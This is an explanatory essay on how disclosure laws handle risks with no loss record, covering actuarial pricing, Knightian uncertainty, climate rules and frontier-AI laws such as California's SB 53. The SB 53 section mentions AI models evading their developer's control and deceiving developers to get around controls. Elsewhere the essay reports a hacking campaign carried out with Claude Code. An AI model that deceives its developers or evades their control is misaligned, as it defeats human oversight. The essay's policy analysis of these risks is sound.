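# Mandatory Risk Disclosure for Risks with No Historical Loss Record

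## How risks are priced, and what a missing loss record takes away

Mandatory risk disclosure requires companies by law to tell investors, and under some laws regulators or the public, what could go wrong with their business. In the United States, a company that wants to sell shares to the public must list such dangers in the "risk factors" section of its filing. The usual justification is that investors who know about a danger will pay less for a company exposed to it. For most dangers, they can look up past losses. These make up a loss record, which people can use to estimate how often losses happen and how large they are. Some of the dangers that companies now disclose have no loss record. The argument over whether disclosure can work without one began with climate change and has since moved to the companies that train the most capable AI systems.

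When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, filed to sell shares in late October 2026, it devoted 93 of the filing's 335 pages to risk factors, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The company listed ordinary worries about keeping staff, and also warned that advanced AI without enough safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors expected the company to be worth more than $1 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. No AI system has ever caused such a catastrophe, but anyone buying the shares still has to decide how much less to pay because of the warning, if anything.

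### From frequency and size to a price

Insurers have the most explicit method for this. In the actuarial textbook *Basic Ratemaking* (2016), Werner and Modlin build a premium from four parts: expected losses, the cost of handling claims, other expenses, and profit. The part that covers losses alone is the pure premium:

pure premium = frequency × average size of a loss

In one worked example, an insurer covers 2,000,000 units (one unit might be one house for one year) and receives 100,000 claims totaling $300 million. The claim frequency is 5%, the average claim is $3,000, and the pure premium is $150 per unit.

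The customer pays more than the $150 pure premium. Another actuarial text, *Premium Foundations*, gives a simplified formula: add fixed expenses to the pure premium, then divide by one minus the shares of the premium that go to variable expenses and profit. With illustrative figures of $10 for fixed expenses, 15% for variable expenses and 5% for profit, the $150 becomes $200. The insurer has to hold capital in case claims exceed premiums, and the profit share provides a return to whoever supplies that capital. An insurer that doubts its $150 estimate will hold more capital or add a margin, and either one adds a charge for uncertainty to the premium.

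Werner and Modlin stress that actuaries use past losses only to estimate future ones. Actuaries adjust past losses for inflation and for changes in the law and the mix of customers. With two million units, past losses are an excellent guide. If claims are independent of one another, sampling error in the frequency changes the pure premium by less than a dollar either way.

An expected loss lowers a share price by similar arithmetic, though nobody itemises the price like this. If a share pays $10 a year forever and investors want a 5% return, they will pay $200 for it. If each year also brings a 1% chance of a disaster that destroys the company and ends the payments, every future payment is worth less because the company may not survive to make it. The share is then worth $10 × 0.99 ÷ (0.05 + 0.01), or $165. Similarly, at the same 5% return, a one-year bond that promises $100 sells for $95.24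 if repayment is certain and $94.29 if there is a 1% chance of getting nothing back. The lower price raises the promised yield by about one percentage point.

These calculations assume that investors want no extra return for bearing the risk. If the disaster would also reduce the value of everything else they own, they would want extra return and so would pay even less for the share or the bond. The calculations also leave out the disaster's harm to people who hold neither.

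An insurer without a usable probability can decline to quote, but a stock market produces a price every trading day whether or not anybody has a probability. The economist John Maynard Keynes wrote in *The General Theory of Employment* (1937) that asset prices move until an investor wavering between two assets sees equal advantage in both, allowing for the investor's doubts and the influence of advice and fashion. By this reasoning, the 1% in the example above is somebody's opinion.

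### Risk, radical uncertainty and ambiguity

Whether an estimate can be more than an opinion depends on a distinction that the economist Frank Knight drew in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Knight reserved the word "risk" for situations in which people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past experience, as with house fires. He used "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to belong to any such group. His example was a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory. The manufacturer will form an estimate, and even a view of how far to trust it, but has no record of similar cases to check it against.

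The difference matters commercially because a business can pool many cases of a measurable risk and treat the losses as a regular cost, like rent. It cannot do that with an estimate about a one-off. Knight conceded that the line is blurry, since every case resembles some others, and people can always form a group if they define similarity loosely enough. Much of the later argument is about how similar the cases in a group need to be.

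Keynes made much the same distinction with different examples. Roulette was not uncertain in his sense, and life expectancy was only slightly uncertain. His examples of uncertainty, about which he wrote "We simply do not know," included the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years and the obsolescence of a new invention.

Risk, in Knight's sense, is a situation in which people know the probabilities or can calculate them. Later writers use "radical uncertainty" for situations in which there is no agreed basis for calculating the probabilities, and perhaps no full list of outcomes. Lawyers and journalists don't keep to this distinction. They use "climate risk" and "risk factors" for both kinds of situation, which causes much confusion.

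Economists use a third term, ambiguity, for choices in which several probabilities are consistent with what people know. In *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011) measured how ambiguity affects insurance prices. They asked American insurers to quote for a portfolio of 1,000 houses, with a $100,000 claim for each damaged house. In one version, two modelling firms agreed that the yearly probability of damage was 1%. In another, both gave a range of 0.5% to 2%. In a third, one firm put it at 0.5% and the other at 2%. On average, the insurers wanted 25% to 30% more for a one-year contract when the probability was ambiguous.

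That figure is weaker evidence of a charge for ambiguity than it looks, because the midpoint between 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, and an insurer who averaged the two numbers would already ask 25% more. Another comparison from the experiment avoids this problem by using the same endpoints in both cases. Insurers wanted 8.5% more for floods and 13.9% more for hurricanes when the firms disagreed than when they shared a range, but 8.3% less for house fires. So the kind of evidence behind a probability seems to affect the price, and economists have built formal models of ambiguity to work out how large the charge should be.

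The last term is the efficient price, which reflects all available information about an asset's value. An efficient price can still turn out to be wrong. If 1% was the best estimate anyone could have made, $165 was an efficient price for the share above even if the company collapsed the next morning. Keynes doubted that prices are efficient when nobody can calculate the odds. He thought that investors then assume existing prices already sum up the future correctly, and copy one another, until some new fear or hope makes valuations change suddenly. Assets still have a price under these conditions, but Chenet, Ryan-Collins and van Lerven (2021), in *Finance, climate-change and radical uncertainty*, go further than Keynes and argue that it cannot be efficient.

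### Ten years without a loss

It helps to see how little a clean record can establish even under generous assumptions. Suppose that a company has sold a product for ten years without a disaster, and that a disaster would cost $10 billion. Assume that the probability of disaster, p, is the same every year, and that what happens in one year has no bearing on the next. The chance of ten clean years in a row is then (1 − p)¹⁰. An actuary can ask how high p could be before ten clean years would be a one-in-twenty fluke:

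(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

This 26% is the 95% upper bound on the yearly probability, and the lower end of the range is zero. Multiplying this range by $10 billion gives a pure premium from near zero to $2.6 billion a year. The share from the earlier example would be worth $200 at the low end and about $24 at the high end.

(The bound does not mean that there is a 95% chance of the true probability being below 26%. To claim that, the actuary would need some view of p before looking at the ten years, and the record cannot supply one.)

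More years without a loss narrow the range slowly. A hundred of them lower the upper bound to about 3%, or $300 million a year, and lowering it to 1% takes about three hundred. Ten years without a loss are consistent with the views of both an investor who puts the annual probability at 0.1% and one who puts it at 10%, although their pure premiums differ by a factor of a hundred.

When a technology changes fast, the loss record supports even less than this, because its early years stop being worth much as evidence. Past frequencies are a guide only where the cases are alike, as Knight insisted, and the product sold in year ten may have little in common with the one sold in year one. Anthropic told investors that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", according to a filing quoted by Boston 25 News. If only the latest year counts as a trial of the current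 product, the same formula puts the upper bound at 95% and the pure premium at up to $9.5 billion. For a newly released model, there is no bound. Safeguards may also improve, in which case the old record would overstate the risk.

Independence between years is doubtful too. Anthropic now uses its models to help build their successors, and it warned, CBS News reported, that a flaw passed on this way could be "difficult to detect or remediate". If every generation of a product shares one hidden flaw, ten years without a loss are closer to a single long trial than to ten separate ones.

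### Three kinds of missing record

"It has never happened" can describe at least three different situations, and people who argue about pricing often merge them.

Some disasters are easy to describe but have not happened yet. For these, years without a loss give some evidence about the probability, as in the calculation above, and an estimate may also come from outside the loss record. No asteroid has destroyed a city in recorded history, but astronomers can estimate the odds from orbits and craters. An empty loss record therefore does not by itself imply radical uncertainty.

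When the record contains only smaller losses, the actuary has to extrapolate, and the result depends on how quickly losses become rarer as they grow. Suppose losses of at least $10 million come once a year. If they become ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in size, a $10 billion loss comes once in 1,000 years and accounts for $10 million of yearly pure premium. If they become only three times rarer, it comes once in 27 years and accounts for about $370 million. The actuary can't determine which pattern is right from a few years of small losses. A large disaster may also have a different cause from the small losses, which would make the extrapolation useless.

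Sometimes nobody has identified the possible outcome. Knight allowed for events so revolutionary and unexpected that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgment. An actuary cannot put a bound on p for such an event, because nobody has defined the event. Nor can a law make a company disclose a danger it has not thought of. Investors can at most keep some money in reserve for surprises in general.

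Physical climate risk, meaning losses from changes in the climate itself, belongs mostly with the smaller losses. Insurers have long records of storms and floods, but the climate is changing, and the worst future losses may fall outside anything in those records. Despite their doubts about pricing, Chenet and colleagues treat much of the uncertainty in climate physics, except for possible tipping points, as "error bars" to which scientists can attach probabilities. High and low emissions paths lead to temperatures only about 0.7°C apart by 2050, but about 3°C apart by 2100. Chenet and colleagues consider damage to any particular building much harder to predict than the warming.

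Transition risk is the danger of losses from new policy, technology and demand as economies cut emissions. Governments have introduced carbon taxes and engine standards piecemeal, but no large economy has been through a rapid shift to net-zero emissions, so there is no record of the losses one would cause. Weather data can't show how likely an abrupt shift is, because that depends on what governments, companies and consumers choose to do. Chenet and colleagues point out that investors' own reactions would in turn affect the outcome.

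AI catastrophe falls under all three headings, which is a large part of why it is hard to discuss. Some smaller losses have already happened. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic's filing describes a hacking campaign, detected in September 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's Claude Code tool against roughly 30 targets and got into a few of them. The company can also describe disasters that have not happened, such as harm on a vast scale from AI-assisted weapons or from systems that people can no longer shut down. And because capabilities are changing so fast, anyone's list of the risks is probably incomplete. The hacking campaign provides some evidence about future hacking campaigns but very little about the other risks.

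### Four positions on disclosure

People who accept the arithmetic above still disagree about what disclosure laws can achieve. Supporters of market pricing say that companies know things about new dangers that investors do not, and that requiring companies to disclose them lets markets price a danger before the first loss. Chenet and colleagues, along with the campaign group Positive Money in *Climate ‘risk’ vs ‘uncertainty’ in financial policymaking* (2019), reply that no amount of disclosure yields an efficient price under radical uncertainty, and that financial regulators should take precautions without waiting for one. Others think the readers who matter are governments, courts and the public, who can act on a warning that no investor can price. Along these lines, Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, called for a second prospectus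 about the dangers to people other than investors. Opponents of special mandates answer that securities law already requires companies to report whatever is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor's decision, and that extra reports on speculative dangers add cost without giving investors anything they can use.

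## What disclosure rules for climate and frontier AI require

### The general duty to list risks

The existing rule that opponents of special mandates rely on is Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the rulebook for the non-financial parts of US securities filings. Under it, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates US securities markets, makes companies discuss the material factors that make an investment in them "speculative or risky". The SEC wrote the duty into its rules in 1982 for companies offering securities, and in 2005 extended it to annual and quarterly reports, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. A public company therefore describes its risks when it sells shares, again every year, and in between if they change materially. (Smaller companies may leave the section out of their periodic reports.)

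Item 105 does not require companies to quantify any risk. They need to consider probability only when deciding which risks to mention. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that whether an uncertain event is material depends on how likely it is and how much it would affect the company. A company that sees a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing everything should weigh that figure when deciding whether to disclose the risk, but its disclosure could read the same if the chance were 1 in 10.

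SEC staff review filings and can ask for changes, but no outside auditor verifies the risk factors. The SEC can penalize a company for a misleading filing, and investors can sue. Buyers in a public offering don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. Fear of lawsuits is one reason risk factor sections are so long. Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026) describes a speech in which SEC Chairman Paul Atkins complained that lawyers compile exhaustive lists of generic hazards so that nobody can later accuse the company of failing to warn investors.

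Atkins opened a review of the whole of Regulation S-K in January 2026, and has suggested two changes to risk factors. One is for the SEC or the companies to keep a shared list, outside the annual report, of risks that apply to most businesses. The other is a safe harbor, which would protect companies from lawsuits if they leave out the effects of widely publicized events. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate* (2026) reported in April that companies asked the SEC for safe harbors while investors argued for keeping robust disclosure. In October, Atkins called an 80-page risk-factor section "crazy", according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *What Trump’s sheriff of Wall Street said in his address* (2026).

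By late November the SEC had proposed new rules on executive pay, and a proposal to let companies report twice a year instead of quarterly was pending. A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) surveys disclosure reforms and mentions no proposal to rewrite Item 105. If the SEC adopts a shared list, many warnings about climate change and AI could be on it, since either could harm almost any business. An AI developer would presumably still have to describe the dangers of its own models.

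### Climate risk

Most climate disclosure rules derive from the 2017 recommendations of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD). The Financial Stability Board, an international body of central banks, regulators and finance ministries, had set up the Task Force to give companies a common way to report. The recommendations were voluntary. FBT Gibbons' *Ninth Circuit Pauses SB 261 Climate Risk Reporting* lists their four headings as governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. A company explains who oversees climate risk, how it could affect the business and how managers find and handle it, and gives figures such as greenhouse gas emissions.

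Under strategy, the Task Force asked companies to describe how they would fare in several scenarios, including one in which warming stays at or below 2°C. A scenario is a possible future with no probability attached. Suppose a cement maker reports that a carbon tax of $100 a ton would cost it $50 million a year. An investor who gives the tax a 10% chance will subtract $5 million from the company's expected yearly profit, and one who gives it a 60% chance will subtract $30 million. The company has supplied the size of the loss in the pure premium formula, but readers have to estimate the frequency themselves.

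IFRS S2, a standard that the International Sustainability Standards Board issued in 2023, succeeded the recommendations. It binds companies only in countries that adopt it, and each country decides which companies must report, who checks the reports and what the penalties are. Companies report yearly, alongside their financial statements. They must use scenario analysis to assess their resilience, though a company with few resources can do a simple version. They must also estimate how climate risks will affect their finances, as a single figure or a range.

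The standard lets a company omit the figure if measuring the effect is so uncertain that the figure would not be useful. The company must then explain why and describe the effect in words. This exception is sensible, since a made-up number may be worse than none. But a risk with no loss record is an obvious candidate for it, so the standard is likely to produce the fewest figures for the risks that investors have the least other information about.

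The European Union's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive is broader, requiring companies to report each year on how climate change affects them and how they affect the climate and society. EU lawmakers agreed in December 2025 to narrow it to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in yearly turnover. An auditor or similar firm checks the reports for signs of error without doing a full audit, a level of review called limited assurance. Member states set the penalties. The original detailed standards called for scenario analysis and, after a phase-in, estimates of the financial effects of climate risks. The EU has since been simplifying these standards.

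The SEC adopted a climate rule in March 2024. It would have required public companies to report material climate risks, and how they manage them, in annual reports and when offering securities. According to Mondaq, larger companies would also have had to report material greenhouse gas emissions, with an outside check on the figures. Companies would not have had to run a scenario analysis, but any that already used one would have had to describe it if it revealed a risk likely to be material.

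The firmest financial figures required by the SEC rule concerned past costs. Each year, a company would have reported its costs from storms, floods and other severe weather in a note to its audited accounts, if they exceeded a minimum amount. Auditors would have checked these notes, which over time would have formed a small loss record for physical risk. No such record was possible for transition risk, or for weather worse than any the company had experienced.

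The SEC's climate disclosure rule never took effect. The agency suspended it in April 2024 while opponents challenged it in court, and stopped defending it in March 2025. On May 29, 2026, the SEC proposed to rescind the rule, arguing that it had lacked the authority to adopt it and that the costs were not justified. Comments on the proposal, *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026), were due August 3. Mondaq notes that rescission would leave in place any duty to report climate matters under the general disclosure rules, so companies would still have to include material climate risks in their risk factors.

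California passed two climate laws in 2023, and both cover private as well as listed companies. SB 261 applies to US companies that do business in the state and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. It requires them to publish a climate-risk report every two years, using the Task Force's headings. The penalty is up to $50,000 a year, according to Gibson Dunn (2025), the law firm representing the business groups that challenged the law. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the maximum penalty is 0.01% of yearly revenue.

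The first SB 261 reports were due on January 1, 2026. On November 18, 2025, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, barred the state from enforcing the law while the appeal continued. *California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261 Implementation Halted* (Hurst, de Bernier and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the order relieved thousands of companies of the deadline. On November 9, 2026, the court ruled 2–1 that SB 261 probably violates the right to free speech, largely because companies would have to publish predictions and subjective judgments. That decision is preliminary, and the case returns to the trial court. The deadline for asking the appeals court for a rehearing is November 23, according to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026).

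SB 253, the other California law, requires companies with more than $1 billion in revenue to report their emissions every year, and provides for outside assurance and penalties of up to $500,000 a year. In the same ruling, issued the day before the first reports were due, the Ninth Circuit let the state collect figures on companies' own emissions and those from the energy they buy. The court found that California probably cannot demand figures for the emissions of suppliers and customers, which companies were to start reporting in 2027. The trial court must now decide whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without that part, and WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) warns that the whole law could still be struck down.

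After these rulings, California can require a company to report its own emissions but not its climate risk. Emissions are a poor substitute because they give some idea of what a carbon tax would cost a company but not of how exposed it is to physical damage. For example, a software firm with tiny emissions may keep all its servers on a flood plain.

### Frontier AI

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the first US state law of this kind for AI. It applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, whose combined revenue with their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

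Everything in SB 53 depends on its definition of catastrophic risk, which is in the statute as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). It is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

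- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out dangers from information that is already public in much the same form, and from lawful activity of the federal government. It sets a minimum size for the loss but no minimum probability. The statute does not define "foreseeable" or "material", so the terms could cover a 1-in-10 danger and perhaps a 1-in-10,000 one. The definition is also not written with shareholders in mind, since a fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage. A developer could lose its entire market value without reaching the $1 billion threshold. Item 105, by contrast, covers an AI disaster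 only insofar as the disaster would hurt the investment.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework describes how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) from theft. The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. The company sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help a novice make a weapon, and can apply them without estimating how likely anyone is to use the model that way.

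Developers must also publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model by the day of its release. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They don't have to use outside evaluators, but they must say so if they didn't. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using models internally, normally every three months. Internal use matters because a model can cause harm before its release, particularly when its developer uses it to build the next one.

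All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. These reports could become the start of a loss record. However, legislators narrowed several categories to incidents that cause harm, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. If someone steals a model's weights, the developer has to report the theft as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

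SB 53 does not require developers to report most near misses, though they can do so voluntarily. This is a weakness if the aim is to estimate the odds of something that has never happened. Aviation regulators learn a lot from near misses because there are far more of them than crashes. Anthropic would probably not have had to report the hacking campaign it detected in 2025 either, since people directed it and there is no sign that it caused deaths or a billion dollars of damage.

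No auditor checks any of these documents. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. The statute protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is a millionth of the value of a $1 trillion company.

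New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 1, 2027, is similar. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises insurers, will oversee these developers. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 adds audits from 2028, which would address part of the complaint about California. But an auditor can check much more easily whether a developer followed its own procedures than whether those procedures would prevent a disaster.

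The EU AI Act has stricter duties and larger penalties. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. Fines can reach 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

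The Act leaves the details to a Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. Signatories write scenarios for how a model could cause serious harm, then estimate the probability and severity of that harm. They report the results for each model to the AI Office, normally before release, and in most cases independent evaluators must also have tested the model. Signatories must report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

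The Code comes closer than any other rule to requiring what an actuary would need. But signatories may express their estimates in words or as a score, and a danger rated "low" could have a probability of 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. Signatories also don't have to estimate severity in money.

### Who can read the AI reports

Investors and insurers can read the frameworks and the transparency reports, although California lets developers black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers that do so must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

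Insurers have no right to see the quarterly summaries on internal use or the incident reports. SB 53 exempts both from California's public records law, along with employees' whistleblower reports. The state can share incident and whistleblower reports with other parts of government. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will also send the legislature and governor a yearly report of anonymized, combined information on incidents. That report might show insurers how often incidents happen across the industry, but not which developers had them. In Europe, the full model reports go to the AI Office, and the public gets summaries at most.

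Even if an internal assessment is confidential, a listed developer could still have to describe a danger it revealed under Item 105 if that danger was material to investors. An insurer can also refuse to quote until the developer shows it the assessment, which is leverage that someone buying a few shares doesn't have.

In the table below, "no" in the three middle columns means that a description is enough.

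| Duty | Probability | Loss estimate | Scenario | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 105 risk factors | No | No | No | Public |
| TCFD (voluntary) and SB 261 (enjoined) | No | No | Yes | Public |
| IFRS S2 | No | Yes, unless too uncertain to be useful | Yes | Public |
| EU sustainability directive, original standards | No | Yes, after a phase-in | Yes | Public |
| SEC climate rule (never in effect) | No | Past severe-weather costs | Only if already in use and a material risk emerges | Public |
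| SB 253 | No | No, only measured emissions | No | Public |
| SB 53 frameworks and transparency reports | No | No | No | Public, with redactions |
| SB 53 internal-use summaries and incident reports | No | No | No | Government only |
| RAISE Act frameworks | No | No | No | Public |
| EU Code of Practice model reports | Yes, in numbers or words | Severity of harm, not necessarily in money | Yes | AI Office; public summaries at most |

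## The case that disclosure lets markets price new risks

Of all these rules, only the EU Code of Practice requires a company to estimate how likely a danger is, and the full estimate goes to a regulator. Supporters of market pricing argue that markets can still price these risks, because once companies reveal how exposed they are, investors can judge the odds themselves, as they do with everything else that affects a share price.

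### Carney's chain

The best-known version of the argument comes from Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England and chairman of the Financial Stability Board. In *Breaking the Tragedy of the Horizon* (2015), a speech to insurers at Lloyd's of London, he said that the worst effects of climate change would come too late to give the people then in charge a direct reason to prevent them. Central banks look two or three years ahead when they set interest rates, and about ten when they guard against financial crises. Carney warned that by the time climate change became a defining problem on that timescale, it might be too late to fix.

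Carney thought insurers had already shown that a business can assess risk using more than its own loss record. Lloyd's underwriters combined storm records with climate science to estimate how changes in the climate alter losses. For example, Lloyd's calculated that a 20 cm rise in sea level at the tip of Manhattan since the 1950s had increased insured losses in New York from Superstorm Sandy by 30%. British insurers also held enough capital to cover losses expected in only 1 year in 200, and they paid their claims and survived 2011, one of the worst years on record.

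However, because many of their policies are short, insurers can raise prices or leave the market as a danger grows, an advantage that shareholders and long-term lenders lack. Even so, Carney cited estimates that insurers' models could be understating losses by as much as 50% if recent weather patterns continued. Insurers have also badly misjudged dangers that develop more slowly. Carney noted that asbestos claims would probably cost them $85 billion in the United States alone.

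As a regulator, Carney worried that investors might ignore the move to a low-carbon economy until a new law or technology made it obvious, then mark down a large range of assets at once and endanger the banks that had lent against them. Prices can fall gradually if investors see the change coming. Six weeks after the speech, the Financial Stability Board proposed the task force that became the TCFD.

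The TCFD's reasoning is that when companies disclose their exposure, investors compare the companies and demand a higher return from the more exposed ones. The return investors demand is a company's cost of capital. When it rises, the company can afford fewer projects, and the money goes elsewhere.

If a disclosure convinces investors that the company in the earlier example has a 1% yearly chance of ruin, and its share price falls from $200 to $165, the $10 each share pays per year becomes a return of about 6.1% instead of 5%. A new factory that faces the same danger and would earn 5.5% is then no longer worth building.

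Investors have to settle on a probability to get from $200 to $165, but they can compare companies without one. Suppose the carbon tax would cost the earlier cement maker $50 million a year and a rival of the same size $10 million. Whatever the chance of the tax, the first company's expected loss is five times the second's. So investors can tell which share to mark down more, though not by how much. I think this comparison depends less on a loss record than any other part of the case for market pricing.

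In *A New Horizon*, Carney (2019) said that markets need three things to anticipate the transition: the right information, proper risk management, and coherent, credible public policy. He did not claim that disclosure alone would be enough. Policy matters because governments decide whether to impose a carbon tax. By committing to a path, a government can show investors how likely the tax is, which companies cannot do.

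### What investors are missing

By 2019, financial firms that managed almost $110 trillion supported the TCFD, according to the Bank of England. But *Mandatory Corporate Climate Disclosures* (Armour, Enriques and Wetzer, 2021) cites a 2020 survey in which only one in fifteen public companies tested its strategy against scenarios, as the TCFD recommends, and even fewer published the results.

The three legal scholars would prefer a proper tax on carbon. The average carbon price at the time was about $3 a ton, while studies suggested that at least $40 to $80 was necessary, and they saw little political hope of closing the gap. Their second-best solution is to help investors price climate risk. They argue that investors underprice it in some cases and overprice it in others, partly because no law makes companies release the information investors need. For instance, a satellite image can show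 that a factory stands on a flood plain, but if its registered owner is an obscure subsidiary, investors can't tell whose shares to mark down.

Armour and colleagues concede that Knightian uncertainty is a core feature of climate change and that it makes probability-based models unreliable. But they argue that investors still need the information, and that publishing it speeds up learning because investors ask better questions, companies gather data to answer them, and analysts build better models. They also say that uncertainty can't explain all the mispricing, because investors seem to misprice even climate risks that could be measured today.

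They go too far when they say that richer information can "only" improve understanding. As they point out, companies that write their own scenarios can paint an artificially rosy picture, which can leave investors worse informed than before. For climate risk, though, the learning argument is fairly convincing, because every year brings new storms, carbon taxes and battery prices against which analysts can check their models.

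### Why silence is not always bad news

Getting companies to disclose these risks may not require a law. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed why sellers might voluntarily reveal nearly everything. Applied to companies, the argument assumes that managers know how exposed their company is and can prove it for free, that they can't get away with lying, and that investors know all this.

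Suppose five companies would each be worth $100 a share if they did not face a hidden danger. The expected losses from it are $0, $10, $20, $30 and $40 a share. Investors know these five figures but not which company each belongs to.

1. If all five stay silent, investors subtract the average loss of $20 and pay $80 for each. The companies with losses of $0 and $10 can prove that their shares are worth $100 and $90, so they speak up.
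2. The other three have an average loss of $30, so investors now pay $70. The company with the $20 loss is worth $80, and it speaks up too.
3. The last two have an average loss of $35, so investors pay $65. The company with the $30 loss is worth $70, and it speaks up.
4. Investors now know that the only silent company is the one with the $40 loss, and they pay $60.

Investors treat silence as bad news, so every company except the worst has a reason to disclose. Economists call this unraveling. Where it works, a disclosure law adds only paperwork.

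Ronald Dye described an exception in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Investors may not be sure that managers know anything, and managers who know nothing can't prove it. If the example included five more companies with the same five losses, but whose managers had never measured them, investors couldn't tell which companies' managers knew their losses.

The companies that know their losses are $0, $10 and $20 still disclose them. The seven that stay silent are five that don't know their losses, which average $20, and two that are hiding losses of $30 and $40. Investors subtract the average loss for all seven and pay about $76 for each company. The two hiding losses are worth only $70 and $60, so they gain by staying silent. The five that don't know are worth $80 on average but sell for less because investors suspect them of hiding something.

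The fewer companies have measured a risk, the less investors mark down those that say nothing about it. If only five companies in a hundred had measured their losses, investors would pay $79.69 for a silent company, and the worst of the silent companies would be overpriced by nearly $20. This makes voluntary disclosure of a new danger less likely, since few companies will have measured it and investors know that.

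Armour and colleagues apply the exception to climate risk and add that companies also stay silent because competitors read disclosures. A company that publishes each site's flood risk also reveals how its supply chain works. If it stays silent, investors can't tell whether it is hiding a danger or a trade secret, so they again pay a blended price. Armour and colleagues think early evidence from Britain's emissions-reporting rule fits this account.

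### What a law can extract

A law that made all ten companies publish whatever they knew would expose the two that were hiding their losses. Their shares would fall to $70 and $60, while shares of the five that don't know their losses would rise to $80, whether a company's true loss was $0 or $40. To tell those five apart, investors would need a law that makes companies find out what their losses are.

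Another reason to require companies to investigate their risks is that managers have an incentive not to look if they only have to disclose what they already know. The SEC's climate rule had this weakness because it left scenario analysis optional.

Armour and colleagues want companies to disclose four things that the TCFD left out or left too loose:

- **Which assets they own.** Companies know this already, and investors could match it with flood maps and satellite data. Armour and colleagues considered letting companies hire an outside assessor instead and publish only its conclusions. They rejected the idea because the company would be paying the assessor and would want a low number, and it could take decades to find out whether a forecast of rare events was any good.
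- **How they would fare in standard scenarios.** A public authority would write the scenarios, as regulators do when they test whether banks could survive a crisis. If every company answers the same question, differences between the answers come from differences in exposure.
- **Emissions across the whole supply chain.** This would apply to the small group of companies behind most emissions. By some estimates, about ninety companies account for up to two-thirds of the total.
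- **How they plan to reach net zero.** A company that claimed to have a plan would have to publish milestones, assumptions and any penalty for missing them, such as a higher interest rate on its bonds. Companies without a serious plan might stop making pledges, which Armour and colleagues would count as a success.

None of these requires a probability. A company either knows the answer already or can work it out, and investors do the rest.

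Now suppose that none of the ten companies can measure its loss. Investors can't infer anything from silence, because they have no reason to think that managers are withholding an estimate. A law requiring estimates would produce only guesses. Even the $80 price would be in doubt, because it depends on investors knowing that the average loss is $20, and without a loss record they may have no good basis for that figure.

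The developer of an advanced AI model is partly in this position. Although its managers don't know the chance that the model will contribute to a catastrophe, they know how it performed in tests for dangerous capabilities, which safeguards failed, and whether there were any near misses. Outsiders can't find out most of this on their own. A law can make developers disclose it and run tests that they would otherwise skip.

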